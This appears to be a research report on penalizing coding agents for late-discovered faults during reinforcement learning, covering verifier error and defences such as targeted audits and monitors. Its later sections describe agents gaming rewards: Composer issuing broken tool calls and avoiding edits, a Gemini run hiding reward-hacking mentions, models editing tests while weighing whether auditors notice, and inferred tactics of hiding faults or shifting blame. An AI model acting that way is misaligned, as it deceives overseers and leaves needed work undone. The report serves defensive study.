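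For merged code, blaming harmless changes should do more damage than missing harmful ones, the opposite of the result in the experiment. The model in the experiment got most problems wrong, so a checker that accepted bad answers had many chances to do so. When only 4% of merged changes are harmful, nearly all the errors can come from blaming the harmless 96%. By the sample-size formula, telling a 4% harm rate from 3% takes about 18,000 changes per version if the signal catches 30% of harmful changes and blames no harmless ones (s = 30%, f = 0%). It takes about 359,000 if the signal catches every harmful change but also blames 70% of harmless ones (s = 100%, f = 70%).

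Other experiments found that models can tolerate random errors. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics. Two runs with 10% of the verdicts flipped achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from correct verdicts.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared patterns of random error on short Python problems. When they reversed the verdicts for whole groups of attempts, scores stayed within one percentage point of the error-free result up to a 20% error rate, although the uncertainty range at that rate included a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.900 to 0.864. Wrong flags on merged code resemble these individual errors, since SZZ flags one commit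 at a time.

Researchers disagree about whether random errors only slow training or also lower the final accuracy. Rad and colleagues predict that a model trained for long enough reaches the same accuracy whenever s − f is positive, but their runs were too short to confirm this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on two small models by giving them more attempts per problem, and the accuracy gap persisted even with much more computing power.

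Part of the disagreement comes from a term that many laboratories add to keep the model close to its starting version. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this term, random errors lead to a strictly worse final policy. The equations of Rad and colleagues also give a worse end point when they include the term. The errors weaken the reward that moves the model away from its starting version, while the term pulls it back as strongly as before.

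Tolerance also depends on the model, so a laboratory can't assume that an error rate one agent tolerated is safe for another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites experiments in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped.

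### Experiments with systematic errors

Errors are systematic when they depend on something in the answer, as the false alarms in the busy file do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal addition and subtraction, using a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

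Both words earned the full reward, but they led to different habits. The model opened an otherwise normal solution with "Certainly". To include "python", it stopped calculating and instead wrote code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common a habit was before training and on whether it tended to accompany right answers, and that the checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly.

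Another checker in the same study rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved normally. The shop's agent avoids a penalty in the same way when it moves code to a quiet file. This would do more harm than switching languages, because an agent that learned to stay out of busy files would leave necessary work undone.

Systematic errors can also come from wrong answer keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct mathematics answers with mistakes the model itself had made. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. The model earned much higher rewards from the wrong answers than from the right ones because it already tended to give the wrong ones. They also corrected 372 of 600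 examples in a human-written set of database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected set were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate.

Earlier work had reported almost no loss from training on wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that data were right. Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most frequent wrong answers as the wrong labels and found little loss in most settings when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. A Qwen model tolerated 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, but on graph problems it got worse when 50% were wrong.

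*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A wrong answer key can teach a mistake only if the model sometimes makes that mistake and is rewarded for it. Otherwise, the example is wasted. For a coding agent, the dangerous faults are therefore the ones it already tends to write and that go unflagged because nobody notices them.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. By that standard, reverts and traced bugs are worse labels than you would expect from a precision of 51%. Some of their errors are nearly random, such as a revert after a customer cancels a feature. But many depend on which file the agent edits, how large the change is, or whether a later fix deletes lines, all of which the agent influences.

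### What a penalty teaches

A penalty makes an action less likely without showing the agent a better one, as in the first section's cache example, but training on failures can still work well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics using only penalties for wrong answers. These models often did as well as models trained by standard methods, which also reward right answers, and kept a wider variety of solutions than models trained only on successes.

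This probably worked because the models could already produce many right answers, so removing wrong ones left useful ones. The penalties were also frequent and nearly always correct. In the example with a 4% harm rate, by contrast, fewer than 4% of merged changes get a penalty, and about half of those penalties are mistakes.

A penalty also discourages far more than the mistake. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) points out that methods such as GRPO penalize every token of a failed attempt equally, including the correct steps. The shop's agent found the slow function, read the right files and ran the tests before it wrote a cache that never expired, and a penalty discourages all of those steps too. With enough data, successful attempts that contain the same good steps make up for this, but when penalties are rare, the rewards and penalties for those steps have fewer chances to balance out.

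A correct late flag may be a more useful negative example than an ordinary failed test, because a harmful change that passed its tests and a review is a near miss. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

Large, rare penalties make training noisier. A penalty of 1 for 4% of changes and a penalty of 100 for 0.04% of changes both lower the reward by 0.04 points on average, but the variance of the second is about 100 times as large. Most training batches would contain no such penalty, and a batch that did would change the model a lot, perhaps because of a false alarm.

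GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which can magnify even a small penalty. Hou notes that this gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts have the same result. Suppose a judge trained on late outcomes has a 2% false alarm rate and scores groups of eight equally good attempts. It will flag at least one attempt in 15% of these groups. If it flags exactly one, that attempt gets −2.65 after scaling and each of the others gets +0.38.

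### Correcting for wrong flags

If a laboratory knows *s* and *f*, it can replace the flag D, which is 1 or 0, with

(D − f) / (s − f)

With s = 50% and f = 2%, a flag then counts as 2.04 and its absence as −0.04, and the average equals the true chance of harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) used the same idea to build a "surrogate reward". Rescaling restores the balance between the penalty and the reward for passing tests, but it adds no information, so comparing the two versions of the agent would still take 24,000 changes per version.

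El Mansouri and colleagues show that rescaling alone has no effect in GRPO when the corrected label is the whole reward, because dividing by the spread cancels it. They also changed the divisor, and they tested a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread. With that variant, their correction raised one small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. The gains on programming problems were smaller, from 9.0% to 10.5% for one model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another.

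A single pair of error rates can't correct errors that differ from case to case. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction, gave it the true error rates, and still found no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. For the shop, using the same *s* and *f* for both files would leave the new file as attractive to the agent as before.

The rates are also harder to measure for late outcomes than for an automatic checker. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500 mathematics problems and made half of the correct answers wrong to see how many the checker would reject. A laboratory studying late outcomes has to find naturally occurring harmful changes, because it can't merge bugs into a shop's software to see how many the customers find. It needs about 100 harmful changes to estimate the sensitivity to within ten percentage points. At a 4% harm rate, that means thoroughly examining about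 2,500 merged changes.

Another approach is to weight each penalty by the probability that the flag is correct. Suppose half of the flags are 90% likely to be right and the other half only 12%, for an average of 51%. Compared with equal penalties, weighting reduces the share of the total penalty that falls on harmless changes from 49% to 19%. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which a checker with a precision of 25% to 39% improved training when its verdicts were used as weights, but did harm when they were used as a strict filter. The weights have to be realistic, however, and the best tracing agents were highly confident in most of their wrong answers.

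A laboratory can also penalize only verified cases, such as those where a test passes just before the suspected commit and fails just after it. Suppose this check confirms 60% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Sensitivity falls from 50% to 30%, but the false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.1% and precision rises to 93%. The number of changes needed per version drops from 24,000 to about 20,000, even though the check discards 40% of the correct flags.

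Rechecking negative verdicts has worked in ordinary training too. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, which uses a small model to recheck only the answers that the main checker rejects, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Verified penalties can still miss faults that are hard to verify. A test can easily reproduce a wrong price, but a deadlock that depends on timing may never appear, so the agent would learn to avoid wrong prices but not deadlocks.

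Error-free human audits of 5,300 randomly chosen changes per version would be as informative as flags on 24,000. Using the audits directly as rewards is less practical. If a laboratory audited 5% of changes, it would have to multiply each penalty by 20 to keep the average penalty right, which would make the variance about 20 times as large as with perfect labels for every change.

The closest experiment suggests that occasional correct labels help only partly. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker in one step out of ten was mostly enough to get past a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behavior that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers.

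Audits are more useful for measuring *s* and *f* separately for different kinds of change. In the example with the two files, the corrected penalty is (0.0776 − 0.06) / 0.44 for the busy file and (0.0216 − 0.01) / 0.29 for the new one. Both equal 0.04, the true chance of harm, so the agent no longer gains by moving its code. But 1,000 audited changes to busy files would contain only about 40 harmful ones, so the estimate of *s* for those files would be accurate only to within about 15 percentage points. The correction also works only for differences the laboratory has thought to measure.

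## How could an agent lower the penalty without writing better code?

An agent can avoid penalties for reverts and bugs by declining risky work, by making its bugs harder to find or trace, or by making its commits harder to revert. Cursor has seen its Composer model avoid risky work when trained on faster feedback. The other behaviors are inferences, since nobody has published a training run that penalized late outcomes.

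### Two loopholes at Cursor

Composer issues tool calls to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

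A model can learn this trick without planning it. Suppose that on hard tasks it makes a real attempt 90% of the time and a broken call the other 10%. Each failed attempt earns 0.75 less than the average reward, while broken calls cause no update. In the simple model from the first section, one failed attempt raises the share of broken calls from 10% to 11.4%, and eight raise it to 58%. This happens because each penalty makes real attempts less likely, and broken calls are the only alternative.

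Composer's reward depends partly on its edits, which created the second loophole. The model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize it, though the post doesn't describe the change.

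A penalty for reverts could create the same loopholes, because a team can't revert code that the agent never wrote. If the online shop's agent had answered the request for faster price pages with questions instead of code, no customer would have been charged at an old exchange rate and nobody would have blamed the agent.

The agent would probably learn to avoid edits more slowly than at Cursor, where any request can produce feedback and it arrives within an hour. Reverts and traced bugs affect only a few percent of changes. But if a laboratory trained a reward model on these late outcomes and used it to score every attempt, the agent could learn the habit just as fast.

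### Google's accidental penalty

Penalties can also remove the evidence of bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

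This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop.

Google's model wrote the penalized words itself and could leave them out. A coding agent has less control over reverts and bug reports, because they usually come from someone else. The two cases are most alike when the agent itself reports or repairs the fault.

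### Four ways to avoid a flag

| What the agent changes | General form | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The work it attempts | It declines, asks questions or picks easy tasks | Observed at Cursor, with faster feedback |
| The chance of discovery | Its faults become harder to notice | Inferred; some agents cheat less when told of an audit |
| The ease of reverting | Its changes become harder to remove | Inferred |
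| The attribution | Later repairs point to another commit | Inferred |

Whether it pays to decline a task depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose an attempt passes its tests and is merged with probability *t*, and later receives a flag with probability *q*. With the earlier reward, R = T − λD, the attempt is worth t − λq on average. If declining earns 0, it is the better choice when λ is greater than t/q. With invented rates:

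| Task | Passes and is merged | Later flagged | Declining pays if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake | 99% | 0.5% | 198 |
| Add an ordinary feature | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Repair a deadlock | 40% | 8% | 5 |

A laboratory might set λ at 10 because flags are rare. The agent would then keep correcting spelling mistakes and adding features but learn to decline to fix deadlocks, where a team may need it most. False alarms make this worse because they raise *q* even when the agent's code is correct.

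An agent that can choose its own tasks already has an incentive to pick easy ones, because it passes more tests that way. A late penalty strengthens this incentive.

The other three responses can also develop without intent to deceive, just as the shop's agent could drift towards files where bug tracing tends to fail. Training could similarly favour faults that people rarely notice, or code that a team can't easily remove because other code depends on it.

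Some agents already consider whether they will be caught. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also said that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted it as cheating if a model edited the tests or changed its solution to satisfy the contradictory one. Five of the seven models cheated, in a total of 467 episodes. In 35% of those episodes, the model reasoned about whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

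In half of the episodes, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change. This notice reduced cheating from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but had no clear effect on the other three models that cheated. The planned test, which pooled five of the seven models, found no significant effect after correction for multiple testing, so the results by model are exploratory. They also concern immediate cheating, and a model that responds to an audit notice may still be unable to predict which bugs people will find two months later.

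### When an agent repairs its own code

An agent has the most influence over its record when it fixes its own mistakes. In data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agent that opened the original PR also opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' PRs, while humans opened 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. The paper cites earlier studies that found individual developers fix roughly half of their own bugs.

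"The same agent" here means the same product, such as Devin, but not necessarily the same version. The data show who opened the fix but not who found the bug. Developers may have found many of these bugs and asked the agent to fix them.

Even so, the agent often decides how the repair appears in the history. The study counted a later PR only if it was classified as a fix, so it did not count repairs made as part of a new feature. An agent that reports its mistake in a separate, clearly labelled PR can therefore end up with a worse record than one that corrects it in a feature PR.

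Suppose the shop's agent had noticed its own caching fault in April and made the same repair that a developer made in the original example. Git blame would trace the repair to the agent's March commit, and the agent would be penalized for a fault no customer had reported.

Whether this discourages repair depends on how the laboratory applies the penalty. If it scores each change separately, the penalty makes the agent less likely to write the March cache but doesn't directly affect the decision to repair it, which the agent makes in a later attempt with its own reward. The penalty can discourage repair if the laboratory adds up all rewards over a long job in which the agent writes and maintains the code, if the laboratory keeps whichever version of the agent has the fewest flags, or if the agent knows the rule and takes it into account.

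In those cases, repairing a fault openly brings a larger penalty, on average, than staying silent. Let *s* be the chance that somebody else will find the fault, and let the penalty for a discovered fault be 1. The expected penalty is then *s* for staying silent and 1 for an open repair. If people would find half of such faults, repairing one doubles the expected penalty. In the earlier example of the yearly tax report, where people find only 20% of faults, it multiplies the penalty by five.

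The laboratory could ignore all repairs by the same agent, but this would distort comparisons. The last column below estimates what share of PRs would still have a verified fix, assuming that PRs with several fixes don't change the proportions.

| Agent | PRs with a verified fix | Fixes by the same agent | PRs with a fix by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 59.2% | 2.2% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 72.7% | 1.0% |
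| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 95.0% | 0.2% |

Codex's rate is 1.6 times Copilot's when all fixes are counted, but about 13 times Copilot's when the agents' own fixes are excluded, mainly because Copilot's users leave nearly all fixes to Copilot. Exempting an agent's own fixes would also let it merge careless code and clean it up later without penalty.

A better compromise is to reduce the penalty for a fault that the agent discloses and repairs itself. Call this reduced penalty *k*. Repair is the better choice if *k* is less than *s*, but *k* must stay above zero, or the agent would lose nothing by introducing faults and then fixing them. For the tax report, *k* could be 0.1. The repair should also earn no ordinary task reward. If the agent received 1 point for passing the tests on the repair and lost only 0.1 for the fault, it would gain 0.9 points by breaking the code and fixing it.

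### Making inaction count

The simplest defence against avoidance is to keep declined tasks in the data and assign them a reward, as Cursor did with broken tool calls. A declined task could earn 0, the same as a failed attempt. If λ is at most 1, a flagged change that passed its tests earns at least 0, so attempting a task never earns less than declining it.

This prevents the laboratory from penalizing an outage more heavily than a misplaced button. The agent may also edit code when it should ask a question. An independent judge could read the request and give credit for necessary questions, but the agent could then learn to write questions that only look necessary.

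Clear instructions may help more than a carefully tuned reward. Ozer and Nti added one sentence to their tasks saying that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. None of the seven models then cheated in any of 280 episodes. The tasks were small and the conflict was easy to recognise, so this doesn't show that an instruction would prevent subtler cheating. But a laboratory can at least tell its agent when it may leave a task unfinished.

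### Independent attribution and disclosure

A separate system should record which changes the agent made and trace later bugs to them, so that the agent can't influence the attribution. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carried any marker of the agent, so relying on markers alone would miss most of its work. A lab that stores the PR number and the merged commit doesn't need them.

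The tracing tool should also rely as little as possible on the agent's own descriptions. The tracing agent that Kondo and colleagues tested worked almost as well without commit messages. Independent tracing still requires repository access and doesn't remove SZZ's ordinary errors.

Disclosure is useful evidence, but a laboratory shouldn't treat it as proof of good work. In the experiment by Ozer and Nti, Kimi K3 cheated by breaking the specification in 83 episodes, and it clearly explained the conflict in 70 of them. Across the three cheating models in the planned part of the study, only 27% of cheating episodes ended with a clear explanation, although the reasoning identified the conflict in 95%. Rewarding disclosure could make these explanations more common without improving the code. For repairs, the laboratory should therefore reduce the penalty only if an independent test confirms that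 the fault existed and is gone.

### Audits of unflagged changes

The other defences do little about faults that nobody finds. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a training record can't reveal which accepted answers are wrong if it contains no evidence of correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. Similarly, flags on merged code can't reveal which unflagged changes are faulty. The paper also proves that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without sacrificing right ones. An audit supplies evidence of correctness that the flags don't.

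Random audits measure hidden faults well but may be too weak to stop an agent from exploiting them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on programming problems with a weak check that the model could get around by supplying its own test function. At the start, 24.2% of its attempts passed by cheating. The paper compared three ways of choosing which passing attempts to run the real tests on, given that only about a third could be tested.

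| Attempts audited | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 training steps |
|---|---|
| Single passing attempts, at random | 46–56% |
| All passing attempts in randomly chosen groups | 36–52% |
| All passing attempts in the groups with the fewest passes | Near zero |

The ranges cover three runs of each method. The targeted audits also needed only about half as many of the resource-intensive checks, because the limit on these checks was a share of passing attempts, and fewer attempts passed once cheating declined.

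Targeting works because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If only one of eight attempts passes, and it passes by cheating, it receives a boost seven times as large as a cheating attempt would in a group where seven of eight pass. Catching a cheating attempt that is the only one to pass therefore prevents much more harm per check.

The size of the penalty also mattered. Suppose two of eight attempts pass by cheating and earn 1 each, while the other six fail and earn 0. If the laboratory catches both cheats and only cancels their rewards, all eight attempts have 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues instead gave a caught cheat a reward as far below failure as a pass is above it, which here would be −1. Training then discourages cheating as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged it. When they only cancelled the reward, targeted audits did no better than audits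 of random groups.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) introduced an arithmetic environment for studying reward hacking and found that flat penalties for detected cheating reduced it while genuine performance kept improving. In the same environment, Li and colleagues tested random audits that divide the correction by the chance of an audit, much like the formula suggested earlier for checking low-risk changes. These audits also reduced cheating, but accuracy on new problems ended 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with targeted audits, probably because large, rare penalties add noise.

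A laboratory could use both kinds of audit on merged code. A random sample would show how many faults go unnoticed, and targeted checks could supply the penalties. The targeted checks could also happen before a merge, by running thorough tests on all eight attempts at a task. Li and colleagues assume that the strong check is reliable, but tests generated for an audit will miss some faults, and an agent that trains against them for long enough may come to favour those faults.

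### Watching what the agent does

Avoidance can be detected from how often an agent edits code long before it can be detected from reverts. Suppose an agent edits code in response to 70% of requests, and a new version does so for 65%. By the sample-size formula used for comparing flags, an 80% chance of detecting this drop takes about 1,400 requests per version. In the earlier example with imperfect flags, detecting a fall in harm from 4% to 3% took 24,000 merged changes per version.

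The laboratory should make this comparison on a fixed set of requests, since users may start asking more questions that need no edit. The set should include hard tasks in known proportions. Otherwise the agent could fix fewer deadlocks and more spelling mistakes while the overall edit rate stayed level. Even on a fixed set, people have to decide whether a fall in edits means avoidance or better judgement.

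A monitor also needs regular updates. In *The Verification Horizon*, the monitor for shortcuts used a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original patch. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examined recent attempts and added new shortcuts to the list. The coding agent solved 60.53% of tasks without using a listed shortcut when trained with the monitor, and 40.22% when trained without it. Without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could stay high even as the share solved without shortcuts fell sharply. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar effort for another coding model, with cleaned-up environments, adversarial screening and audits throughout training. This work uncovered many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up procedures did not cover.

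Pattern lists work best when evasion involves a visible action, such as a search or a refusal. They are much less useful for catching code whose faults people seldom notice, because an agent writes it with the same commands as good code.

When a laboratory sees a habit spreading, it still has to find out which part of the reward is causing it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. If the edit rate fell, a laboratory might use such a method to find out whether the penalty for late outcomes was the cause or whether it had discarded examples it should have kept, as happened with Composer's broken tool calls.
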